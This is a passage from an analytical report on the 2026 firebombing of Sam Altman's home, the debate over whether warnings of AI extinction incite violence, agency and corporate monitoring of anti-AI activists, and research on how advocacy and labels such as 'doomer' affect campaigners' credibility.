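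State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Federal prosecutors added charges of damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes Molotov cocktails in federal law. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said the authorities would treat the attack as "an act of domestic terrorism". American law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime, so none of the charges was for domestic terrorism itself.

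Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

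Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy and doesn't implicate any campaign group.

Both main campaign groups had come across him online. PauseAI said he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", which could equally refer to peaceful campaigning or violence. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it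 would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Days before the firebombing, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a plan for a local data center, and Gibson found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported that police had shared no details about a suspect or motive. It also cited the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence and had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. By July, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), violent threats against AI companies were rising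 and turning into real security incidents. Not all of this hostility has to do with a pause, since someone who threatens a councillor over a data center may know nothing about superintelligence.

Nonviolent protest also became more confrontational. On 10 August more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, a very different crime from attempted murder. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, makes the sit-in sound like an assault, although in the article it is the police who "stormed" the lobby. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, organised the sit-in. In their joint statement, a student complained about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' influence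 on elections.

### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

Two days after the attack on Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers" needed to take a serious look at what they had "helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the media critic who had compared doomers to doomsday cultists in 2023, made the argument more fully to Goldman. She accepted that Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, never advocates violence. But she argued that if prominent people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised when someone takes extreme action. In her view, apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She considered the November lockdown a warning sign.

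Incitement has a much narrower meaning in American law. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Saying that AI will probably kill everyone falls far short of that standard. Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt are making the looser claim that such warnings raise the risk of violence, which could be true even if every speaker is peaceful and sincere.

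A person who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone may come to see attacking them as self-defence. He would also have to believe that the attack would reduce the danger. That is implausible, because OpenAI could appoint a new chief executive and its competitors would carry on, but someone in a mental health crisis may not think that far ahead. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't think it was appropriate to blame the AI safety community for the attack. He did accept that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and he called for continuing work to prevent radicalisation.

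To show that the warnings cause violence, researchers would need to compare people who have heard them with similar people who have not. They can't run experiments on real attacks, but they could run a survey experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's and ask participants afterwards whether they approved of violence against AI executives. They could also check whether threats increase after prominent warnings. In an individual case, investigators could check old messages to see whether the person was violent or hostile before becoming interested in AI.

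GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites the closest thing to such evidence, a study from the same year that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show which causes the other, or whether something else, such as distrust of institutions, causes both. Fear of technology also includes much more than fear of extinction, and very few people who approve of violence in a survey ever commit any. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against public officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. Any bitter dispute might therefore lead to some attacks, whatever the advocates said.

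A single case can show less than either side would like. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, it is good evidence that fear of extinction influenced his choice of target, but not that he would have been peaceful without that fear. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the illness might have led him to attack someone else for another reason, or he might have attacked nobody, since most people with psychosis never attack anyone.

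One case also can't show how often the fear leads to violence. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. If that holds for all American adults, nearly 200 million people share the concern, and almost none of them have attacked anyone over it. The warnings could still raise the risk of violence slightly, and with an audience that size, a slight increase could get someone killed.

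Several people on X replied to Krishnan that AI executives had often warned of disaster too. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and a few hours after the attack he wrote in a blog post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". This is a good reply to anyone who blames only the doomers, but it doesn't rebut the claim that warnings cause violence. If they do, the executives' warnings would too, perhaps more effectively, since they come from people who build the technology.

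However, Altman presents AI as a danger that companies can manage, while Yudkowsky thinks that everyone will almost certainly die unless governments stop it. If despair makes people violent, Yudkowsky's message is probably more dangerous. But people who promote AI can also cause despair. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) cites experts who blame talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive for creating a sense of desperation. Andreessen's claim that preventable deaths are "a form of murder" could also give a disturbed accelerationist a reason to attack a regulator. Anyone who holds advocates responsible for what their most unstable listener might do should apply the same standard to Andreessen.

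If the warnings were proven to cause some violence, that would not make them false. Advocates would have reason to choose their words carefully, for example by giving a probability instead of announcing that everyone is about to die, but the violence would not be a reason to keep quiet about a real danger to billions of people.

### The official category

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes the documents as a sign that agencies were turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists". The documents also use the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism", which appears to be a new domestic security classification, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech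 extremism' amid AI backlash*.

The FBI and Homeland Security already defined a domestic violent extremist as someone in the United States who pursues political or social goals at least partly through unlawful force or violence, without direction or inspiration from a foreign terrorist group. The agencies add that advocacy, activism and strong rhetoric may be constitutionally protected. If the new category simply applies this definition to people whose motive is hostility to technology, it would include a person who firebombed an executive's house because of AI, but not a senator who proposed a ban on superintelligence or the students in OpenAI's lobby.

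The documents cover much more than violence. New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that advances in AI over the next five years could contribute to "large-scale protests" as well as "anti-tech violent extremist activity", putting a constitutional right and a crime in the same forecast. A Virginia bulletin concerned anti-government extremists, influenced by conspiracy theories, who might carry out surveillance or "pre-operational planning" around technology facilities. Other documents dealt with online hostility towards technology leaders and possible attacks on data centers and power systems. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* observes that the authorities seem to group varied ideologies together. A pause on frontier AI might satisfy only a researcher worried about extinction, and not a conspiracy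 theorist or a resident worried about electricity bills.

The agencies have reason to worry. Someone shot at a councillor's house and someone firebombed Altman's, and police would be negligent not to consider who might be next. Predicting a large protest can also be innocent, since a city has to decide how many officers to send. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates individuals who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

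Civil-liberties advocates mainly object that the documents treat things peaceful protesters commonly do as suspicious, including taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, said intelligence reports had historically treated protest, "or even simply having strong opinions", as a precursor to violence. He called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" because they are often vague and let officers see what they want to see.

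This matters even if every officer is honest, because when attackers are rare and the reported behaviour is common, nearly everyone in police files will be harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100,000 people who protest against AI is planning an attack, and that 90% of attackers and 20% of peaceful protesters photograph a building's entrances. If police received a report on everyone who did, they would have about 20,000 reports on peaceful people for each report on an attacker.

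The political climate strengthens the objection. Computing reports that White House officials had directed agencies to look harder at movements they regarded as hostile to American institutions, capitalism or Christianity. An official who wanted to could apply that description to a campaign to shut down the country's most valuable new industry. Heavy policing might also make violence more likely, because people investigated for lawful protest have less reason to trust lawful methods.

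### How researchers separate campaigners from extremists

Terrorism researchers generally distinguish extremists from advocates of regulation more clearly than the agencies do. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that groups that want to eradicate technology violently are clearly distinct from groups that want regulation or a pause. He finds anti-technology extremism in three older movements: insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. They hate technology for different reasons, but all see it as a single "mega-machine" whose parts depend on one another, and so believe the only solution is to dismantle all of it.

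Most pause advocates object to one technology at one stage of its development, unlike Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who objected to industrial society as a whole and killed three people with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. Many people in AI safety hope that a safe superintelligence will eventually cure diseases and end poverty.

In the article for GNET (the Global Network on Extremism and Technology), Jordyn Abrams uses a broader definition. It covers violent extremists whose final goal is entirely about technology, whether they want to destroy the industrial system or a single technology such as AI. It also covers existing extremist movements that borrow anti-technology ideas for some other purpose. Abrams also acknowledges that legitimate grievances have driven much of the wider hostility to AI.

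If the allegations against him are true, Moreno-Gama would fit Abrams's definition more easily than Lubrano's, because nothing in the published charges connects him with anarchism, eco-extremism or fascism. Abrams's definition therefore better covers a lone attacker worried only about AI. But it depends heavily on the word "violent". Stop AI wants governments to destroy every leading AI model, a goal close to one Abrams describes, and only its promise of nonviolence keeps it out of the category. When journalists and officials shorten "anti-tech violent extremism" to "anti-tech extremism", they remove the word that excludes peaceful groups.

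| Definition | What it covers | Does it cover PauseAI? | Does it cover Stop AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Homeland Security, general | Unlawful force or violence for political or social goals | No | No, while it remains nonviolent |
| Leaked documents, as reported | Anti-technology violence, with protest and photography among the things to watch | No, but its protesters could end up in reports | The same |
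| Lubrano | Movements that want to eradicate technology violently | No | No, while it remains nonviolent |
| Abrams | Violent extremism aimed at technology, or borrowing anti-technology ideas | No | No, though its goal is similar |

Lubrano's distinction doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt, because he is classifying groups and she is worried about individuals on the edges of peaceful ones. PauseAI could be an entirely legitimate campaign and still, very occasionally, attract someone dangerous. Lubrano accepts that resentment can lead to more extreme behaviour at the margins, but he blames this on people ignoring the campaigners' concerns, as he says happened with the Luddites. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the groups.

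### What Anthropic monitors

AI companies also monitor their opponents. In September 2026 the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development, and taking a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment, but readers can check much of the story against the company's job advertisements and its employees' public remarks.

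The claim that Anthropic monitors protests is well supported. Keon Ellison, who manages its security operations center, said in a 2025 podcast that an alert from a contractor, Samdesk, gave the company an hour's warning that organisers had moved a protest forward. Anthropic then sent an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. The claim that Anthropic regards activism as a threat is also accurate. Its job advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, online by June 2026, lists "activism" alongside crime and insider risk among the global threats to identify, assess and track. Boguslaw quotes similar wording from a later advertisement for a more junior job.

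There is less evidence that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful activists. It told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". An older Anthropic job advertisement, *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, describes such investigations as a way to judge the credibility and severity of threats to executives or other staff, and doesn't mention activism. On that account, the company watches protests as events and investigates people who seem threatening. But outsiders can't tell whether its staff keep to that distinction, or what a protester would have to do to become a person of interest.

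"Pre-crime" comes from a Philip K. Dick story about police who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. It seems to be Boguslaw's term, not Anthropic's. The company's security program manager said in the podcast that the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative" threat management. That is ordinary language in corporate security, though it would be alarming if applied to lawful protest. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) repeats "pre-crime" in its headline and says the advertised job will use the approach, which goes further than the wording Boguslaw quotes from the advertisement.

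Both articles also describe a man who told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police but declined to show them the messages, citing its policy. He told the San Francisco Standard that he hadn't been serious, and prosecutors did not charge him. The case is a reasonable example of the problem with reporting people for what they say to a chatbot, since the police could not judge the threat for themselves. But Anthropic reported him for an apparent death threat rather than for his opinions about AI, so the case is a bad example of surveillance of activists. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, which could face serious liability if it kept quiet and someone then committed a crime. He also expected that as AI companies became more hated, they would face more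 pressure to report people who should not be targets.

AI companies have good reason to protect their staff after a lockdown and a firebombing. But a company that lists activism alongside terrorism encourages its security staff to think of protesters as potential attackers. Anthropic could track a protest that might block a hotel entrance without calling activism itself a threat.

### How guilt by association works

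The accusation against one man became an accusation against a movement in several steps, and each is easy to make without noticing.

Any organisation that lets anyone join will eventually admit some people it later wishes it had kept out. Moreno-Gama's link to PauseAI began with its public Discord server, which was open to anyone in the world. He posted 34 messages there over about two years, or roughly one every three weeks. Elmore said that he "didn't get any further in onboarding" and that PauseAI US organised its own work elsewhere. But the group could not deny that he had been on its server, and that sounds a lot like saying he was part of the group.

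The similar names then made PauseAI and Stop AI look like one group. Kirchner and his cofounder, Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI before they started Stop AI, but Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted illegal civil disobedience. A reader who misses that detail may conclude that one organisation was responsible for both the November threats and the April firebombing.

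Shared vocabulary appeared to confirm the connection, but using the word "extinction" does not show that someone belongs to a violent movement, since Altman has used it too. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about "impending extinction", and PauseAI's campaigners also talk about extinction. His message about midnight resembles the title of *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which Elmore appears.

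Finally, people treated one violent person as typical. Krishnan's post blamed "the doomers", a word that can mean the accused man, PauseAI's volunteers, Yudkowsky, or a professor who puts the risk at 10%. When one label covers all of them, anything one of them does seems to reflect on the rest. "Extremist" has the same effect. People apply it to a firebomber because of his methods and to a pause advocate because of her demands, so a listener who hears both uses may assume that the advocate shares the firebomber's methods.

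A violent person's ties to a group are sometimes fair evidence against it, depending on whether the group recruited him, gave him authority, encouraged him, or knew what he was planning and did nothing. By that standard, Stop AI deserves more scrutiny than PauseAI, because Kirchner was one of its founders. The group says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence. People can reasonably ask how a group that deliberately breaks the law makes sure its members don't go from blocking doors to violence. They have much less reason to ask that of PauseAI, which rejects lawbreaking, and none to ask it of a voter who tells a pollster she would like a pause.

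## What studies and events show about advocates' credibility

People who ask for a pause can lose credibility because of the proposal itself or because someone labels them for making it. Suppose a scientist proposes a pause on television, a senator calls her an extremist, and viewers trust her less afterwards. They may dislike the proposal, in which case she would have lost their trust without the senator's remark. Or the label may have put them off, in which case she might have lost just as much trust for a milder proposal that drew the same label.

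Researchers have tested several times whether advocacy lowers climate scientists' credibility, but apparently never whether it does so for people who want to pause AI. As of December 2026, there also appears to be no published experiment that measures the label's effect by having people hear the same AI warning with and without a word such as "doomer" or "alarmist" and then rate the speaker.

### Experiments on AI warnings

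The closest evidence about who can persuade people that AI is dangerous comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026. In the first round, the firm cited warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, instead of citing the three executives, the firm described the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Warnings that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to participants.

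The groups were small, and the firm also changed other parts of the script. The second version, for example, included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Neither script relied on an independent scientist or a campaigner, so conservatives may have distrusted these three men in particular rather than everyone who warns about AI.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. But the study compared topics, not speakers. Someone can find extinction too remote to act on and still think the person warning of it is honest and well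 informed.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The questions were about the size of the risk and how much priority it deserved, so the answers can't show whether anyone's trust in the speakers changed.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. In some versions of the post, Wilson only described new evidence. In others he called for action on climate change or for a specific policy. One of the researchers recounts in The Conversation that Wilson remained about as credible when he called for action or argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. He lost credibility only when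 he argued for building more nuclear plants. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* gives the sample size as 1,235 and quotes the researchers' conclusion, published in 2017, that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate.

The test was mild because participants read only one post, never saw Wilson argue his case, and rated all his statements as more scientific than political. Conservatives trusted him less regardless of what he posted.

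Some of the same researchers then tested whether controversy explained the result. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, had 2,453 Americans read a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He either gave information, proposed a law to warn the public, or proposed a controversial law regulating people's behaviour. The controversial law lowered his credibility on only one topic, flu, where he proposed compulsory annual shots for all Americans. His score fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. On severe weather, the controversial law raised his score by 0.26 points.

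Participants rated compulsory flu shots the most controversial of the four controversial laws, so the results fit the idea that people punish a scientist for an unpopular proposal rather than for advocacy itself. The proposals affected Wilson's credibility partly by changing what participants thought his motives were, especially whether he wanted to serve the public or persuade it. Beall and colleagues corrected several figures in 2019 after finding errors in their data, but all the significant results held up.

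Scientists who join a protest may lose no more credibility than those who only endorse it. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) asked 2,856 Americans to read about a climate protest, either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist joined the protest, endorsed it from outside, or did not appear. Joining did not reduce his credibility more than endorsing did. His involvement did not lower trust in environmental scientists in general, but it did not increase support for the activists or their cause either. Nobody rated him in a version where he stayed silent, so the experiment can't rule out that endorsing and joining both reduced his credibility.

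Taking sides in party politics damages credibility much more. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, about three times the drop for backing compulsory flu shots, and lowered trust that it was unbiased by 0.63.

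The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus, 37% of Trump supporters who hadn't been shown news of the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by between 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, which was much less than the fall in their trust in *Nature*. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose only slightly, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

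If these results carry over to AI, a scientist who calls for a temporary pause should lose little trust, because most people like the idea when a pollster describes it. A scientist who endorses airstrikes on data centers should lose more. One who seems to be campaigning for a party could lose a lot of trust among that party's opponents. That risk grew after Sanders became the best-known politician calling for a pause and Trump called the danger a hoax.

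But climate scientists broadly agree on the main facts, while AI researchers disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility. A reader might therefore take an AI researcher's call for a pause as a sign that the researcher belongs to one faction. Many pause advocates are not scientists, and these experiments provide little evidence about how people judge volunteer protesters.

### Stereotypes of activists

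None of those experiments used an insult. The closest research to a test of one is *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues, 2013), which reports five studies on why people avoid supporting causes they agree with. *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) explains that in pilot studies, Canadian students and Americans recruited online imagined a typical feminist or environmentalist as militant, eccentric and unhygienic.

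In one of the main studies, students read about either a "typical" feminist who took part in rallies or an unusual one who held social events to raise money. They then read an article under her name about the obstacles women face. Students who thought the writer was a typical feminist were less inclined to support women's rights initiatives. In a study of 140 Americans, participants likewise found a militant environmentalist less persuasive, partly because they didn't want to be associated with him.

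"Doomer" probably works similarly, by calling to mind a gloomy young man whom few people want to resemble. However, Bashir and colleagues changed what the activist did as well as which stereotype she fitted, so some students may have just disliked rallies. They also measured what participants intended to do. A person could think a doomer is honest and well informed and still not want to join his group. That reluctance would harm the campaign but not his credibility.

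Stereotypes of activists vary between groups, and some are positive, according to an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. People may therefore picture the nurses and union organisers in the Freeze AI campaign differently from how they picture a "doomer".

### Executives who build what they warn about

Advocates can also lose credibility by ignoring their own advice. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) described an invented climate researcher who told an audience to use less energy. About 3,000 Americans took part, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). In one version, someone in the audience asked how much energy the researcher used at home. On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.55 if the answer was "not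 much" and zero if it was "a lot".

The same team repeated the test with 3,646 people in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019). This time the scores were 0.51 and 0.07. Participants were also less likely to support a policy if its advocate used a lot of energy. A second study found that researchers who had since cut their energy use lost much less credibility.

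These are large effects, but part of the gap comes from how the team measured credibility. One of the six statements participants rated was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. If everyone had gone from full agreement to full disagreement on that statement alone, the score would have fallen by 0.33, three quarters of the 0.44 gap in 2019. The statement's real share of the gap is probably much smaller, since answers to the six statements tended to move together and support for the policies fell too.

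| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues, 2017 | 1,235 US adults | What a climate scientist advocated | Less credible only when he wanted nuclear power |
| Beall and colleagues, 2017 | 2,453 US adults | Information, a mild law or a controversial law | Controversial law cost credibility on one topic of four |
| Zhang, 2023 | 4,260 US adults | Whether they read that *Nature* had endorsed Biden | Trump supporters' trust fell by 0.63 to 0.85 standard deviations |
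| Dablander and colleagues, 2025 | 2,856 US adults | A scientist's part in a protest | No loss of credibility |
| Bashir and colleagues, 2013 | Students and online samples | Typical or unusual activist | Typical activist inspired less action |
| Attari and colleagues, 2019 | 3,646 US adults | A climate researcher's home energy use | Credibility of 0.07 if high, 0.51 if low |

An AI executive who warns of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology is a more serious case than a climate scientist with a large electricity bill, because the executive is adding to the danger, while the scientist's home energy use makes almost no difference to the climate. Listeners may also conclude that the executive's warning is insincere, reasoning that anyone who expected a disaster would stop.

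Amodei gives the race with authoritarian states as his reason for not stopping. The researcher described in Attari and colleagues' experiments gave no such reason, so the experiments can't show how many people would accept one. For someone who works in AI, the nearest equivalent to cutting one's energy use is leaving the industry, as Coxon did. PauseAI's campaigners start with a credibility advantage because they have never built frontier AI.

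### Polls on trust

Polls are consistent with this, although they can't show why people distrust executives. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (June 2026) found that people trusted independent scientists on AI and did not trust chief executives. CARMA, a firm that analyses media coverage, found that chief executives made up almost half of the people commenting on AI in the coverage it studied but were among the least trusted sources, while academics were the most trusted.

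According to Fortune (2026), an NBC News poll found that 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. AI executives' warnings may have contributed to this. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that bleak warnings help a company raise money but frighten its potential customers.

Americans distrust most institutions on AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust in each institution to use AI responsibly, which is the share of respondents who trust it minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored −14, better than large technology companies in general (−18) or news organisations (−22). Only the respondents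 themselves, their relatives and their friends had positive scores.

Trust in scientists also depends on which scientists people have in mind. In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that a panel of American adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025 viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because respondents thought AI science was having unintended consequences. Opinions about AI scientists were also less tied to politics. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) likewise found, in a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

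These surveys group scientists who build AI with scientists who warn about it. A person who thinks AI research is having unintended consequences might distrust the builders and trust their critics more. Both surveys also ended before Trump and the executives fell out in September 2026, so opinions may have become more partisan since.

Pollsters rarely ask about advocates themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, one in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Respondents' top three choices to decide how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies. No public poll seems to track trust in PauseAI or Stop AI, and most people have probably never heard of either.

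### Access, money and careers

Advocates often have to rely on channels that already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. A channel with millions of subscribers would get more views whatever people thought of ControlAI, though viewers may also trust a familiar presenter more than a campaign group.

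Some politicians will listen to advocates of a pause. PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 that eight of the Parliament's members attended, and its German branch says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. One member of the European Parliament, who evidently thought PauseAI was credible, told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without more public support.

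Raising money has been harder. PauseAI's global organisation, which is separate from PauseAI US, had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. In mid-2026 it announced that its money would run out in October and that it needed $300,000 a year to survive. The super PAC Leading the Future started with commitments more than 150 times as large as PauseAI's three-year total. Some donors may have turned PauseAI down because of its reputation, but others may have thought a pause was impossible or preferred to fund research. About 200 people were applying to volunteer for PauseAI every month, so its reputation can't have put everyone off.

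The two best-known scientists to warn about AI have done well professionally. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. The prize was for discoveries he made decades earlier, so it isn't an endorsement of his warnings, but the warnings didn't stop him from winning it. According to the podcast *AI, Honestly*, he puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20% and calls that figure "a wild guess".

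Calling for a pause did not stop governments and donors from supporting Bengio. In November 2023, months after he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, the British government announced that he would lead an international scientific report on AI safety, which dozens of countries backed. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to design safer AI, with about $30 million from donors.

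Both men were already famous, however, and could lose some respect without much harm. A doctoral student who missed out on a job after signing the same letter would not appear in the news, and might never learn why. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a summary of a conversation with a writer who covers Silicon Valley, describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label there and claims that status affects how many people choose to work on AI capabilities and how many on safety. If so, the label mostly harms people at the start of their careers. This is one observer's impression, though, and nobody seems to have counted the people who made that choice.

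### Why the record can't isolate a label

Critics don't label advocates at random, so comparing labelled advocates with unlabelled ones can overstate a label's effect. Suppose the public trusts 50% of unlabelled advocates and only 30% of those whom critics call extremists. The label seems to lower trust by 20 points. But if critics choose the people with the most drastic demands, the public might have trusted only 33% of them without the label, and the label would have lowered trust by 3 points.

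The opposite mistake is also possible, because critics have more reason to attack people who are getting through to an audience. Sacks, for example, cast doubt on Coxon's resignation only after it had drawn a huge audience. Labels may therefore go to advocates whose credibility is already rising, which would make the labels look harmless or even helpful.

Comparing polls from before and after an attack doesn't isolate the attack's effect either. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's "HOAX" post came so close together that any of them could have caused a change in trust that month.

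Advocates' credibility also depends on their audience. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the worry that advocacy will undermine science's credibility with the public from the worry that colleagues will doubt the scientists' ability to produce objective knowledge. Saying on television that AI could kill everyone, without the technical caveats, may help an AI researcher convince more viewers even as it annoys more colleagues.

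Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and observed that debate over extinction had started to turn tribal, with each side calling the other names. The experts least worried about AI safety were also the least familiar with its basic concepts. They might change their minds after learning more, or they might have avoided the subject because they already thought it was silly. Labels could keep researchers unfamiliar with the subject by making them less willing to read the arguments, but Field's survey didn't test this.

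Access to officials is a poor measure of whether they believe an advocate, because they have other concerns too. A legislator's assistant may think an advocate is honest and right about the danger but refuse a meeting because it would be politically risky. Or the assistant may have doubts but arrange the meeting anyway because voters have been calling about AI.

Members of the public can also react differently to candour. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists who openly acknowledged their values sometimes lost credibility. People's reactions depended partly on whether they shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion matched those values. A pause advocate who says that protecting future generations matters more to her than faster economic growth could gain some voters' trust and lose that of others.

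### An experiment that would settle the question

To measure separately how a demand and a label affect an advocate's credibility, researchers could show participants the same short profile of an invented AI scientist who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. For half the participants, the profile would also say that she calls for a temporary pause. Within each half, a third would read nothing more, a third would read a critic's objection that earlier warnings about AI had not come true, and a third would read the same objection from the same critic, who would also call her a doomer.

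Comparing the two groups that read no criticism would measure how much trust advocates lose by asking for a pause. Comparing the group that read only the objection with the group that read the objection plus "doomer" would measure how much trust they lose because of the word. Without the objection-only group, a drop in trust might only mean that participants found the critic's argument convincing.

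Participants should rate the scientist's competence and honesty separately. The researchers should then offer them one of her articles to read, as Zhang did with *Nature*, to see whether the label changes what people do. Repeating the questions two weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

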